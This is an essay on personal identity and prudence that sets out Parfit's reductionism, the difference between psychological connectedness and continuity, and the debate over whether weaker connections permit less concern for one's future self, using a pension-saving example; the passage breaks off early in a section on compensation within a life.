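# Personal identity reductionism and the authority of a person's future selves

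## Later selves, psychological connectedness and prudence

Personal identity over time is whatever makes a person today the same person as someone who lived years ago or who will be alive years from now. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in, and their disagreement bears on how much people should give up now for their own futures. Take a 25-year-old deciding how much of her pay to put into a pension that she cannot touch until she is 65, when she could otherwise spend the money on studio time for her band. By 65 she will have forgotten most of what fills her days now, the band will mean little to her, and she will probably like quiet evenings and a garden, which seem pointless to her today.

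That person will of course be her, but it is less clear whether this settles how much she has reason to care. Shoemaker and Tobia (2018), in *Personal Identity*, use almost the same case to illustrate the ordinary assumption that a future retiree has a claim on someone to save money now only if that person will be the retiree. This assumption makes identity necessary for having any claim, but it leaves open how strong the claim is and whether it weakens as the retiree comes to have less in common with the saver.

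### What identity consists in

Derek Parfit sorted the main accounts of personal identity into two groups in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On the reductionist view, a person's identity over time just consists in more particular facts, such as the continued existence of enough of the brain, or the memories, intentions and character traits that link the person at one time with the person at another. Someone who knew all these facts would know everything there is to know about whether the same person still existed. On the non-reductionist view, identity is a further fact beyond these links, and it is all-or-nothing. In the best-known version, this further fact is the existence of a soul, a purely mental thing distinct from the brain, the body and the experiences. Parfit had earlier called reductionism the Complex View and non-reductionism the Simple View in *Personal Identity and Rationality*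 (1982).

Parfit's favourite comparison was between persons and nations. He took it from David Hume, who likened the soul to a republic. A nation's existence consists only in its citizens living together in certain ways on a territory. Its survival consists in continuities of population, land, culture and government, all of which come in degrees. When these hold only in part, there may be no answer to whether the same nation still exists, and nobody finds this mysterious. Parfit also gives the example of a club that stops meeting. Some years later, a few of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If the old rules don't cover this case, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club. But anyone who knows who met, when, and under what rules has all the information, and only has to choose how to describe it.

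Reductionists think that persons are like nations in this respect, and most people balk at the idea. If an operation were going to leave someone with half of their memories and half of their character, the question "Will that be me?" would seem to demand a yes or a no. Parfit granted this. He thought that most people believe the non-reductionist view, or would if asked, and that they are mistaken. He also granted that the comparison with nations is not strict. History offers many real cases in which one can choose whether to say that a nation is still the same one, while real borderline cases of persons are rare, and persons, unlike nations, are organisms. He thought these factual differences were important, but that the two kinds of identity are still alike in their general nature.

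On all of these views, nothing between 25 and 65 need make it unclear whether the 25-year-old is still alive. The nation comparison is relevant to her instead because it shows how much change a single name can cover. Parfit liked to talk of a person's "successive selves", but he warned against taking the phrase literally, because it resembles the way historians divide England into Anglo-Saxon, medieval and Tudor England without supposing that there were three countries. He also thought the phrase suits only lives with a sharp break. Where the change is slow, he recommended talking directly about how much connects the person at one time with the person at another. "Later self" is likewise best read as shorthand for the same person at a later time.

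Parfit listed John Locke and Hume as the early reductionists, followed in the twentieth century by Paul Grice, A. J. Ayer, Anthony Quinton, J. L. Mackie, John Perry and David Lewis. He listed Joseph Butler, Thomas Reid, Roderick Chisholm, Peter Geach and Richard Swinburne as non-reductionists, and found Kant, Bernard Williams and David Wiggins hard to place. Reid, an eighteenth-century critic of Locke, thought that people speak of the identity of ships and trees only "for the conveniency of speech", whereas the identity of a person "admits not of degrees". The reductionist idea is much older outside Europe. In one of the Buddhist texts that Parfit collected, a monk tells a king that "Nagasena" is only a name, and that no person can be found behind it.

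This two-way division is a little too simple. Shoemaker and Tobia point out that Parfit conflated the claim that there are no souls with the claim that facts about identity reduce to facts about brains, bodies and mental events. Nearly all current theorists accept that there are no souls (Swinburne is an exception), but someone can accept this and still believe in a further fact, as Mark Johnston did in the 1980s. Reductionists also don't have to treat psychology as central to identity. Animalists such as Eric Olson hold that a person is a human animal and lasts as long as the organism does. On this view, the fading of the 25-year-old's memories doesn't affect whether the 65-year-old is her. It may still affect how much she should care about the 65-year-old, since Olson separates identity from whatever grounds people's practical concerns.

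Professional philosophers tend to favour some form of reductionism. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers questioned 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show that, of the 1,615 whose answers on personal identity counted, 44 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 19 per cent a biological view and 15 per cent a further-fact view. Another 32 per cent gave some other response (respondents could endorse more than one answer). The further-fact view, which Parfit ascribed to most people, is therefore a minority view among philosophers, although the large share of "other" responses makes the overall distribution less clear.

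### Connectedness and continuity

Locke thought that memory makes someone the same person as an earlier human being. The standard objection goes back to Reid. Suppose a woman of 80 remembers being 40, and at 40 she remembered being ten, but at 80 she remembers nothing of being ten. On Locke's test, the woman of 80 is the same person as the woman of 40, who is the same person as the child, but the woman of 80 is not the same person as the child. This is impossible, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

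Parfit repaired the account by distinguishing two relations. *Psychological connectedness* consists of direct links between a person at two times. Some of these links are memories, as when someone sees a red car on Tuesday morning and recalls it that afternoon, an example from Ahmed's *Rationality and Future Discounting* (2018). Other links hold when a person carries out an earlier intention or keeps a belief, a desire or a character trait. There may be thousands of such links or only one, so connectedness comes in degrees. *Psychological continuity* is a chain of overlapping strong connections. It either holds or does not, and it can span a whole life even if no single link does.

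A toy calculation shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the 25-year-old has 100 psychological states, counting memories, aims, tastes, beliefs and traits equally. Each decade, 70% of her states survive and new ones replace the rest, so she always has 100.

| Age | States from age 25 that survive | States from ten years earlier that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | |
| 35 | 70 | 70 |
| 45 | 49 | 70 |
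| 55 | 34 | 70 |
| 65 | 24 | 70 |

If a "strong" link is one that preserves more than half of the states, every decade-long link in the right-hand column is strong, so the woman of 65 is psychologically continuous with her 25-year-old self. But only about 24 of the original 100 states remain at 65 (0.7⁴ = 0.2401), so the two are only weakly connected.

The example uses decades only for convenience. Parfit's own threshold applies to a single day. A connection is strong if the number of direct links over any day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person. This test is much easier to pass. Losing 30 states in 100 over ten years means losing roughly one in 10,000 per day, so almost nothing is lost across any one of the roughly 14,600 daily links in the forty years. The toy model is crude in other ways. It gives a belief about a bus timetable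 the same weight as a lifelong ambition, whereas Parfit allowed, as Ahmed notes, that some connections might deserve more weight than others, for example because they are more distinctive. It also assumes that all states fade at the same rate, which is unrealistic.

With longer lives, connectedness could disappear altogether while continuity remained. Parfit imagined people with everlasting bodies whose memories, plans and characters change so gradually that direct links last for about 500 years. If one of them mentioned having once explored the Himalayas, a listener could not assume that the speaker remembered the trip, resembled the explorer in any way, or still had any of the explorer's plans. Human lives are too short for such a complete loss of connectedness, but a good deal of it can still be lost over forty years.

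Weak connectedness need not be a misfortune, either, since the degree of connectedness measures how much of a person carries over, not whether the changes are for the better. Parfit imagined hypnosis that rids him of his untidiness, his laziness, his fear of flying, his addiction to nicotine and all memory of a wretched life. The treatment would break many connections, and he might be glad of it.

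### Prudence and the reasons for counting the future less

Prudence, as philosophers use the word, is the requirement to do what is best for oneself over one's whole life. Philosophers usually add a further demand, *equal concern* (also known as temporal neutrality), which is that a benefit or harm should have the same weight wherever in one's life it falls. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the classic statement of this demand. A prudent person still spends more money at 25 than at 65 if it does more good at 25, but equal concern rules out treating the same amount of pain or enjoyment as less important because of when it comes.

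Parfit's example in the 1982 paper is similar to the pension case. A young man spends money that would benefit him more in old age if he invested it, because he expects to share little of his character or ambitions with the old man he will become. He knows he is acting against his own interests. The dispute is over whether he is also being irrational, and to understand it we have to distinguish his motive from several others that would lead to the same behaviour.

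Much of what looks like caring less about the future has other explanations. Most people would rather have $100 now than in a year, and Ahmed gives three reasons. They could invest the money and have more by then. They may expect to be richer in a year, so an extra $100 would matter less to them. They might also die, or something else might go wrong, in the meantime. None of these reasons applies to welfare itself when the person is certain to receive it. Welfare cannot be invested, and by definition one unit of it is worth as much as the next.

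Two kinds of discounting remain once we set aside money and uncertainty. *Pure time preference*, in the narrow sense, is caring less about later welfare merely because it is later. (Ahmed applies the term to any preference for earlier welfare under certainty, and calls the narrow kind "dogmatic".) A *connectedness discount* is caring less about a later self because fewer or weaker connections lead to it. Since connections generally weaken with time, the two discounts will often lead to the same choice, and in a life as smooth as the toy model they might produce curves of the same shape. But they rest on different reasons, which lead to different results in unusual cases. Someone who slept for forty years and woke with every memory and aim intact would be far from their earlier self in time but closely connected to it. The reverse is true of someone whose character will be transformed by a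 brain injury next month. Shoemaker and Tobia retell the story, possibly part myth, of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman whose friends said that he was "no longer Gage" after an iron rod passed through his head in 1848.

Plato thought that pure time preference was only a failure of imagination, with distant pains looking small as distant objects do. Parfit proposed a thought experiment to test this. A volunteer imagines a certain pain and a certain pleasure as vividly as possible without knowing when either would occur, then learns that the pain would come at once and the pleasure in a year. If the volunteer is then told that the pleasure would come at once and the pain in a year, they may well become more willing to accept the pair. Timing could not have made the imagining less vivid, since the volunteer did it before learning the timing. Parfit expected that many people would shift in this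 way, but he did not run the experiment.

The kinds of discounting can lead to different decisions about the same pension. Suppose that $100 saved at 25 grows at 3 per cent a year above inflation, to about $326 at 65, and that a dollar buys the same amount of welfare at either age. With equal concern and no uncertainty, the 25-year-old should save, because $326 is worth more to her than $100. If she thinks she has a nine in ten chance of living to 65, the later sum is worth about $294 to her, and she should still save. A pure time preference of 5 per cent a year would alone reduce its value to about $46, and she would spend the money now. If her concern were proportional to the share of surviving states, 24 in 100, the later sum would be worth about $78 and she would also spend, though whether concern should follow the count so simply is a separate question. Only the adjustment for uncertainty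 is acceptable on every view, including equal concern, because a benefit that may never arrive is worth less than a certain one.

### Welfare and preferences

The example of a pension draws attention only to the later self's welfare, such as whether she will be warm, well fed and free of pain. Suppose instead that the 25-year-old can buy a share in a farmhouse studio with her friends, under an agreement that binds them all for life, and that she expects to wish at 65 that she had never signed. She has to consider how much it matters that the agreement may leave the 65-year-old worse off, and also how much it matters that the 65-year-old will be against it. The second question is about the *authority* of a preference, meaning the weight it has in deciding what should be done now, whether or not anyone holds it now.

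How much a person should care about a future self's welfare and how far she should defer to its values are separate questions, though people often confuse them. A 25-year-old might give a toothache at 65 exactly the weight of a toothache tomorrow and still see no reason to defer to the 65-year-old's opinions about music, money or politics. Parfit discusses a similar example from Thomas Nagel. A man now values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, and believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. He may be so convinced that his future values are worthless that he gives them no weight in his decisions now. Or he may treat his present and future values alike as mere preferences, and make sure he can still become respectable later. Neither response settles how much his suffering in twenty years should matter to him today.

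The degree of psychological connectedness between a person's earlier and later selves does not determine whether they share the same preferences. A woman could forget nearly everything about her twenties yet keep all the convictions she formed then, or she could remember those years in detail and regret every aim she had. Desires and character traits are among the psychological connections, so a conflict of values does reduce connectedness, but connectedness can also be low for other reasons, such as memory loss.

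How clearly the two questions can be separated depends on what welfare is. Hedonists, who think a life goes well to the extent that it is happy, can separate them easily, because for them the later self's wishes matter if and only if frustrating them would make her unhappy. On a desire-fulfilment theory, what is best for people is what best fulfils their desires throughout their lives. Thwarting the 65-year-old's desires is then itself a harm to her, and the question about preferences becomes a question about which desires to count. Others believe that some things, such as knowledge or being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them. On that view, both earlier and later selves can be wrong about their own good.

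The central dispute is about how much weight a person should give to her future welfare. On one view, which Parfit based on reductionism, she may rationally care less about a later self to the extent that her psychological connections to it are fewer or weaker. On the opposing view, which Sidgwick took to be part of the common notion of rationality, prudence requires a 25-year-old to give a benefit or harm at 65 the same weight as an equal one today, however few or weak those connections are.

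## Parfit's argument that weaker connections permit less concern

Parfit thought that the 25-year-old who spends her pension money on studio time may be acting against her own interests without being irrational. He argued for this in the 1982 paper and again two years later in *Reasons and Persons*. In the book he acknowledged that critics had persuaded him that two of his earlier arguments were bad, but he kept the conclusion.

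### Why a shallower fact is not enough

In 1982, Parfit considered and set aside a short argument from reductionism to lesser concern. If there is no further fact, personal identity involves less than most people believe. When a fact involves less than we thought, it becomes more plausible that the fact matters less, or not at all. So the 25-year-old might conclude that being the same person as the pensioner matters less than she supposed.

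But "less" here only means less than before. Identity may have far outweighed everything else before, and it may still do so. Someone who learns that she has eight million pounds rather than ten million is poorer than she thought, but she can still pay the rent. The argument also gives the woman no reason to favour her near future over her far future. For a reductionist, identity is no deeper between 25 and 26 than between 25 and 65, so its lack of depth would reduce her concern for her whole future evenly.

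Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, doubted that metaphysical depth has much to do with how much people care about their futures. Hardly anyone infers the importance of their own future from a theory of identity. People care about themselves and those they love, and few suppose that they need a reason to. Adams quoted the philosopher Susan Wolf, whom Parfit had converted to reductionism and who found that her interest in persons had not dropped "a bit". Parfit reported that he had become less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about other people. These reports don't establish which reaction is justified.

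### The argument from degrees

Parfit relied instead on a different consequence of reductionism, that some of what identity consists in comes in degrees. His 1982 argument runs as follows.

1. A person's identity over time consists only in psychological continuity and connectedness, together with the bodily continuity that supports them.
2. Connectedness comes in degrees and is generally weaker over longer periods.
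3. Whenever a relation that matters is weaker, one can attach less importance to it without being irrational.
4. So it is not irrational for a person to care less now about those parts of her future to which she is now less closely connected.

For the sake of argument, Parfit granted that mere distance in time is no reason to care less, that identity has supreme importance, and that a person with no concern for her own future would be irrational. But even if a 25-year-old must care about her future because it is hers, it does not follow that she must care equally about all of it.

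The premise that a relation can matter less when it holds to a lesser degree fits many relations, including Parfit's examples of friendship, complicity, relevance and progress. Few people think it irrational to hold that a slight acquaintance matters less than a close friendship, or that lending robbers a car without asking questions matters less than planning the robbery. Parfit thought a defender of equal concern would have to call all such judgements irrational, and he doubted that many people could honestly do so.

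The resulting discount looks quite unlike ordinary impatience, because it will seldom apply over the near future. A person is about as closely connected to herself next month as to herself tomorrow, and perhaps not much less closely to herself next year. The connections weaken much more over several decades. Whatever the exact formula for the discount, the argument therefore doesn't justify being unable to wait until Friday for a treat.

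By 1984 Parfit had withdrawn this defence of the conclusion, because the philosopher Shelly Kagan had pointed out that it begs the question. A defender of equal concern can agree about friendship and complicity and still hold that connectedness is an exception. They might say that a very great loss of connectedness would justify less concern, but that no ordinary life contains so great a loss. If this is right, the general premise is false, and one cannot use it to rule out the exception that makes it false. Parfit compared this to someone who draws white marbles from a container until the last one, which is black, and then argues that it must be white because every marble is white.

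The book's replacement argument depends on a claim about what matters in survival, which Parfit defended with an imaginary case of division. McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, retells it with identical triplets. One triplet's body is fatally injured, while his brothers have lost their cerebral hemispheres but still have living bodies. A surgeon transplants one of his hemispheres into each brother's head. People can survive the loss of a hemisphere, so with only one transplant he would apparently have survived in that brother's body. Two transplants produce two different people, and he cannot be both. Parfit concluded that he is neither, but that his relation to each contains what matters in ordinary survival. It would be strange to regard a double success as a death. What matters must therefore be continuity and connectedness, the relations in which identity normally consists,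 and not identity itself.

Parfit supposed that he would have a day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years. Connectedness is one of his two reasons for special concern about his own future, and he will be much less connected to himself in forty years than to himself tomorrow. He concluded that it cannot be irrational to care less about the later pain, since one of his reasons for caring will hold to a much lesser degree.

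This is an improvement, but it still has a gap. A ground for concern might have its full force once it passes some threshold, just as everyone who passes a driving test gets the same licence, however narrowly they passed. Adams noted that Parfit had only asserted that his view "cannot be defensibly denied". Adams thought it common sense that a person's connections to himself a week from now give him as much reason for concern as his slightly closer connections to himself tomorrow. That seems right about a week, and someone could say the same about forty years. But a defender of equal concern must show more than that a threshold is coherent. They must show that anyone who lets concern fall with connectedness is irrational, and Adams did not try to show this. He said he did not wish to dispute the point, and claimed only that he could reasonably treat his whole life as a project and care equally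 about all of it.

### A permission, and the stronger claim

Adams's level concern is compatible with everything Parfit concluded. The requirement of equal concern is meant to bind every rational person, so one case in which someone may rationally depart from it refutes it. Parfit therefore did not try to prove that anyone has to discount, which he thought would be hard to show. He accepted that some relations have thresholds beyond which people may ignore variations in degree, and that actual lives may always contain enough connectedness to make equal concern reasonable. A person would have to regard the relation as less significant only if hardly any connectedness remained. A 25-year-old could therefore save for age 65 as though it were next week, or discount it, without being irrational.

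Readers often take Parfit to require less concern where psychological connections are weaker, when he only permits it. Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, found this mistake in Wolf, who read Parfit as saying that we should care about ourselves and each other to the degree that these relations hold. *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, a study of impatient consumers, likewise attributes to him the view that concern for a future self "should be scaled" by connectedness. Wolf had asked why a parent should make a much-loved child less happy for the sake of an adult she loves so little, given how weakly small children are connected to the adults they will become. This is a powerful objection to requiring parents to scale their concern, but a much weaker one to permitting it, since a permission leaves them free to give the adult full weight. A parent who gave the adult less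 weight would have to answer a charge of neglect, but that charge is about what parents owe their children, and it can be justified even if the parent is perfectly rational.

Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, wrote that Parfit's claim that weaker connections permit less concern "seems too modest", because concern should be proportional to the relations that matter. If connectedness is a reason for concern, then less connectedness means less reason, and a woman who cares as much about herself at 65 as at 26 cares more than her reasons support. Brink himself rejects any discount for weaker connections, so he is strengthening a view he opposes.

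Parfit could reply by appealing to his view that continuity and connectedness both matter, and that there is no exact answer to how much each matters relative to the other. Someone who gives most of the weight to continuity, which holds as fully at 65 as at 26, will discount very little, while someone who gives more weight to connectedness will discount a lot. If nothing settles the weights precisely, a range of attitudes will be rational. It is harder to see how that range could include perfectly equal concern, unless one also accepts a threshold.

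McMahan builds the stronger idea into an account of interests. On his account, the strength of a person's present interest in a future benefit depends on how large the benefit will be and how strongly she is now related to herself as she will be when it comes. The relevant links, which he calls the "prudential unity relations", include connectedness and continuity, but he counts two mental states as connected only if both are states of the same functioning brain tissue. On Parfit's view, having one's body painlessly destroyed and a perfect replica created would be as good as ordinary survival, but on McMahan's it would remove any basis for egoistic concern.

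McMahan adds another link, the continuing capacity for consciousness. Suppose a process is about to erase all of a person's memories, beliefs, desires and dispositions while the brain stays conscious, and someone will torture the person's body immediately afterwards. McMahan thinks it would be rational for the person to fear the torture, although no psychological connection would survive. But he thinks this link alone supports at most much weaker concern about future benefits, or about anything in the more distant future.

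McMahan's account explains some common beliefs about death. If death is bad only because it takes away good life, then the worst time to die is just after one begins to exist, which most people find very implausible. On his account, a fetus that dies loses many years but is hardly related to the person who would have lived them, so its present interest in them is weak. By the same reasoning, a painless injury before birth can seem trivial. The obvious answer is that the injury will frustrate strong interests that the later person will have. McMahan now thinks this answer fails in many cases, because the injured person's loves and ambitions will belong to the life she actually leads.

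The pension case is similar. Parfit describes the woman who spends instead of saving as acting against her own interests, perhaps rationally. On McMahan's account, her interest at 25 in being comfortable at 65 is weak, so she may be giving up little, judged by her interests at 25. But she will have a strong interest in that comfort at 65, and how much that later interest counts at 25 still has to be settled.

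### Whether all of one's future is equally one's own

A defender of equal concern can reply that the woman will be just as much herself at 65 as at 26. If she should care about her future because it is hers, she should care about all of it equally.

In the book, Parfit first objected that this reply assumes that identity is what matters, which the division case was supposed to refute, but he thought the reply fails even if we grant the assumption. If identity were a further fact, it would be a profound truth that all of her future is equally hers, and the argument would be a good one. For a reductionist, he said, this is true but trivial, like the claim that all of a person's relatives are equally his relatives. We can use "relative" in a sense that has no degrees and in which the relatives of my relatives are always my relatives. Parfit thought it a profound truth about evolution that, in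 this sense, the birds outside his window were literally his relatives, as extremely distant cousins, but it is trivial that they were as much his relatives as his own children would be. If a man leaves the largest shares of his money to his children, his cousins cannot claim equal shares on the ground that they are equally his relatives, because the same argument would entitle the birds to equal shares.

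Parfit noticed that the comparison is imperfect, because we can tell the cousins that some relatives are closer than others, but we cannot say that some parts of the woman's future are more hers than others. He replied that identity in the strict sense is just her relation to herself, which everything has to itself and which cannot have degrees. Modern Austria is just as much Austria as the Austria of the Habsburgs was, but a descendant of the emperors could fairly call this trivial. The interesting part of identity over time is how the woman at 25 is related to herself at 65, and that relation does partly come in degrees.

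Brink thinks Parfit's analogy uses the wrong kind of family property. An estate belongs to one member of the family, so dividing it is like deciding what a single stage of a life should do with its own resources. A whole person's resources are more like an asset that the entire extended family owns. If a family owns a house in common, equal shares seem right, even though some members are much more closely related to each other than to the rest.

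The 25-year-old's money could be treated like her estate or like the family house. Parfit would say that concern always belongs to someone at a particular time, so the question is how much she should care at 25 about herself at 65. Brink can agree that she decides at 25 and still deny that this makes the money hers to spend as a 25-year-old. Governments act for nations most of whose members are absent when decisions are made, and he thinks a present self can act for the whole temporally extended person in the same way. This is a clever use of the reductionists' favourite comparison, and it doesn't require souls or further facts. But it assumes that the representative has a duty of equal concern for all her constituents, and Parfit's supporters will ask where that duty comes from. Brink answers that the person who makes the sacrifice is the same person who later receives the benefit, and so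 is compensated. His rejoinder therefore shows that the estate is not the only possible model, but it can't establish equal concern without the argument about compensation.

### Recovery, self-directed change and continuity

Brink also thinks the discount has an absurd consequence for self-improvement, which is a standard example of what prudence demands. An addict who gives up his addiction, along with its habits and way of life, may change a great deal, as may a neo-Nazi who learns tolerance. If concern falls with connectedness, each has less prudential reason to improve, because he will be less connected to the improved person, and improving himself starts to look like doing a favour for somebody else.

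An example with invented numbers shows how serious this is. Suppose that an addict's concern for his future self is proportional to the share of his present psychological states that will survive. In ten years he expects a welfare of 20 if he remains addicted, with 60 per cent of his present states intact, and a welfare of 50 if he recovers, with only 40 per cent intact. Recovery is then worth 20 to him now, and continued addiction is worth 12. He should still recover, but the advantage of recovery has shrunk from 30 to 8. If recovery would raise his welfare only to 28, it would be worth 11.2 to him now, less than the 12 for continued addiction.

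Parfit defended only a permission, so he need not tell the addict to reason like this, but even permitting it is uncomfortable. His discussion of imaginary fusions, in which two people merge into one, offers a fuller answer. He says there that how much someone's relation to the resulting person is worth to him depends both on how closely they are connected and on whether he regards that person's features as good or bad. Someone whose life was given meaning only by Wagner's music and the struggle for socialism should dread merging with a Conservative who hated Wagner. Fusion with a different person might change him just as much and yet be better than ordinary survival. In the same way, an addict who loses his craving may gain more than he loses.

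*Persons in Prospect* gives a good reason to distrust this answer. It argues that Parfit conflates two questions under the phrase "what matters in survival": why someone should have an interest in surviving, and why he should have any special concern for the self who will survive. The features that the addict values help explain why he would want to become the recovered man. They do not explain how much the recovered man's toothache should matter to him now, which is what the discount is about. It would be odd if he had to mind the toothache more because he admired the person who would have it.

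Part of Brink's own diagnosis gives Parfit a better reply. Brink defines connectedness by the influence of a person's earlier states and actions on later ones, so change does not necessarily reduce it. Someone who moves to a new career after rethinking her priorities is connected to her earlier self through the rethinking. Brink says people stay connected as long as they play a suitable part in shaping their own changes of character. An addict who decides to recover, and works at it, therefore stays connected to the man he becomes, and the discount gives him no less reason to recover. If Parfit accepts this, the addict is no longer a problem for his view.

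Parfit would have to give up some of the discount in return, though far from all of it, because a person directs only some of the changes in her life. The 25-year-old will not decide to forget most of her twenties, and she probably won't reason her way into preferring quiet evenings. Parfit could also resist Brink's definition, since influence cannot be all that matters. Teachers shape their pupils' characters without being connected to them as they are to their own later selves. Parfit described natural changes of character as preserving continuity, and added that most people want some of their traits to last. They want a kind of connectedness that well-reasoned change does not provide.

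Brink also objects that Parfit relies on the wrong relation, connectedness. Reductionists have to define identity by continuity because of Reid's problem about chains of memory. The woman will be psychologically continuous with her present self both at 26 and at 65. If concern rests on what identity consists in, that basis for concern will not have weakened by the time she is 65.

Parfit (1973) first answered that continuity, although all-or-nothing in its logic, just involves connectedness, which has degrees. This is too quick, because a chain of equally strong links does not get weaker as it gets longer. In the book, Parfit gave a better answer by asking whether continuity could be all that matters. Suppose someone is about to lose every memory of her past experiences, so that in two days she will remember only tomorrow. Her memories will still form an overlapping chain from day to day,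 yet most people would deeply regret the loss. She could also stop loving everyone she now loves without any break in continuity, and she would have reason to regret that too.

Parfit also imagined people who reproduce by dividing, as amoebae do. The first, Eve, is continuous with all her descendants, including Quinquagesima, the fiftieth in one line of descent. Quinquagesima might inherit Eve's ability to speak and swim, but no memories of Eve's life and none of the traits that set Eve apart from the others. If continuity were all that mattered, Eve's relation to Quinquagesima would be as good as her relation to her immediate successors, which is hard to believe.

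These cases make it very plausible that connectedness matters. They are weaker evidence for a discount, because a woman who dreads losing her memories might dread a toothache after the loss just as much as one before it. McMahan's torture case also suggests this, at least for severe pain in the immediate future. So Brink is wrong if he thinks that the definition of identity settles the matter, but Parfit still needed to show that the value of staying connected justifies giving less weight to the pains of a less connected self.

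### The extreme view

So far both sides have assumed that psychological relations can justify some special concern for one's own future, which Parfit called the Moderate Claim. A number of philosophers deny this, a position he called the Extreme Claim. Butler wrote that, on a view like Locke's, it would be a mistake to think our present self has any stake in "what will befall us tomorrow". Swinburne thinks that if identity were only a matter of continuities, we ought to be indifferent to whether we live or die. Both count this against reductionism, but some reductionists accept the conclusion. John Perry held that he has no more reason to prevent his own future pain than a stranger's, unless the pain would interfere with his present projects.

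In his 1982 reply to Butler and Swinburne, Parfit argued that the continuities must have some importance on any view, because without memory and intention a person could not act, plan or even think. He then compared the further fact to the sun and the continuities to the moon, which looks faint in daytime but may be the brightest thing in the sky once the sun sets. Likewise, the continuities may matter most once we reject the further fact, as reductionists do.

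Parfit retracted all this in 1984, crediting the objection to Milton Wachsberg. Swinburne can agree that continuity is very important when the further fact also holds, without accepting that it has any importance when the further fact is absent. Similarly, the moon may look bright at night, but its brightness is irrelevant if only sunlight counts. Parfit also rejected a comparison with love for our children. We seem to have reasons for special concern about them that do not depend on being identical to them, but someone who doubts that there is any reason for special concern about oneself can raise the same doubt about one's children. A person also anticipates his own pain in a way that he does not anticipate his child's, however much the child's pain distresses him, and perhaps only the further fact could justify such anticipation.

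Parfit's final position was that people can defensibly accept or deny the Extreme Claim. He didn't think our feelings could settle the question, because evolution would have given us special concern for our own futures whether or not we had reason for it. The fact that everyone has this concern is therefore no evidence that it is justified. Adams suggested a way to resist a parallel claim about guilt, that nobody deserves punishment if reductionism is true. He asked why people who come to believe that physical and psychological continuity are enough for identity shouldn't also come to regard them as enough for responsibility. A reductionist can similarly ask why they shouldn't be enough to justify concern. This shows that someone who stops believing in the further fact need not keep their old standard for what justifies concern, though it doesn't refute Perry.

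According to the Extreme Claim, we have no special reason to care about any part of our lives. The claim therefore does not help defenders of equal concern, who need a reason for caring that applies in full to every part. Parfit did not think it refuted prudence either, since people can reasonably reject it. His discount argument is aimed at people who reject it because they think, as he did, that the psychological relations give us reasons to care.

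### Revised Prudence

In the 1982 paper, Parfit called the view that remains "Revised Prudence". It holds that a rational person should still be chiefly concerned with her own future, but may care less about those parts of it to which she is now less closely connected. This gives up what Parfit called the heart of the classical view, that it is irrational for anyone to do what she knows will be worse for herself. On the revised view, the 25-year-old who spends the money is not necessarily irrational, even though she knows that it would do her more good at 65.

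By the time of the book, Parfit thought that the revised theory was not really a theory of self-interest. He classed it as a version of what he called the Critical Present-aim Theory, on which people's reasons depend on what they care about now, provided that those concerns are not irrational. The revised theory also changes the force of calling someone imprudent, which usually means calling her foolish. If imprudence need not be irrational, Parfit expected the word to become like "unchaste", which many people now hear as a description rather than a criticism.

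Parfit gave the example of a boy who starts to smoke, hardly caring that this may make him suffer greatly fifty years later. Parfit found such behaviour tragic and wanted grounds for criticising it in every case, so he proposed treating great imprudence as morally wrong. Under the revised theory, the boy is irrational only if he discounts his future too steeply, and Parfit admitted that the theory still needed to explain what makes a discount too steep.

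## Arguments for equal concern for one's whole life

According to Parfit's argument, it would not be irrational for the 25-year-old to put money into her pension or to spend it on the band. Defenders of equal concern think she has to save if she knows the money would do her more good at 65. Some of them find this self-evident. Others base it on the fact that she will benefit from her own sacrifice, or on what it takes for a person to act at all.

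### Sidgwick's principle

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick looked for practical principles that are self-evident without being empty. He rejected "One ought to aim at one's own good" as empty because we could define "good" as whatever one ought to aim at. Adding "on the whole" gives the principle some content. A person's good on the whole is the sum of the goods of different moments in her life, and Sidgwick thought that the date of a good makes no difference to its importance: "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". It follows that nobody should prefer a smaller good today to a larger one later. He found this as evident as the axiom that equals added to equals make equal wholes. He was a hedonist, but he thought the principle applied to any kind of good that adds up over a lifetime.

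The words "as such" allow much unequal treatment of different parts of a life. Sidgwick allowed people to prefer a present good because it is more certain, and to give more weight to a week ten years away if they will be more capable of happiness then. In *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, Brink adds that a prudent person may devote more resources to the prime of life.

Brink also explains how equal concern can allow for uncertainty. He takes the principle to be primarily a claim about objective reasons, which depend on the facts, whether or not a person knows them. Her subjective reasons depend on what she believes or could reasonably believe. If the woman will in fact be alive at 65, her interests at that age already give her objective reasons as strong as those her present interests give her. But since she can't be sure she will live that long, it may be subjectively rational to give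 those later interests less weight.

Some philosophers think that the order of events in a life affects how good it is. For example, one life might have 20, 40, 60 and 80 units of welfare in successive twenty-year periods, and another the same amounts in reverse. Both total 200 units, but someone who values an upward course will prefer the life that improves. Brink doesn't defend this view, but he thinks equal concern can accommodate it, because if the view is right, putting the good years late makes the whole life better. He compares this to a parent who cares equally about two children but spends more on the one with a serious disability.

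This allowance makes the principle easier to satisfy than it looks. The 25-year-old could spend everything now and say she is showing equal concern for her whole life, because a glorious youth makes a life better as a whole. But this claim would have to be about her whole life, and as true when she is 65 as when she is 25. Most people who spend too much in their twenties are not relying on such a claim.

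Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and economist, called temporal bias "ethically indefensible" in 1928. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls rejected Sidgwick's utilitarianism but agreed with him on this point, and made the same allowances for uncertainty and for changes in a person's capacity for enjoyment. Scheffler (2021), in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, calls this a rare point of agreement between leading Kantians and utilitarians. But he thinks Sidgwick was almost certainly wrong to regard the principle of equal concern as common sense, because most people have firm preferences that conflict with it, however commonsensical it may sound. Anyone who doesn't find the principle self-evident will therefore want an argument for it.

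### Repayment within a life

Equal concern requires people to make sacrifices, and Brink thinks we should be able to justify them. The traditional justification is that the person is compensated. If a woman gives up some studio time at 25 and gets something better at 65, she is no worse off overall.

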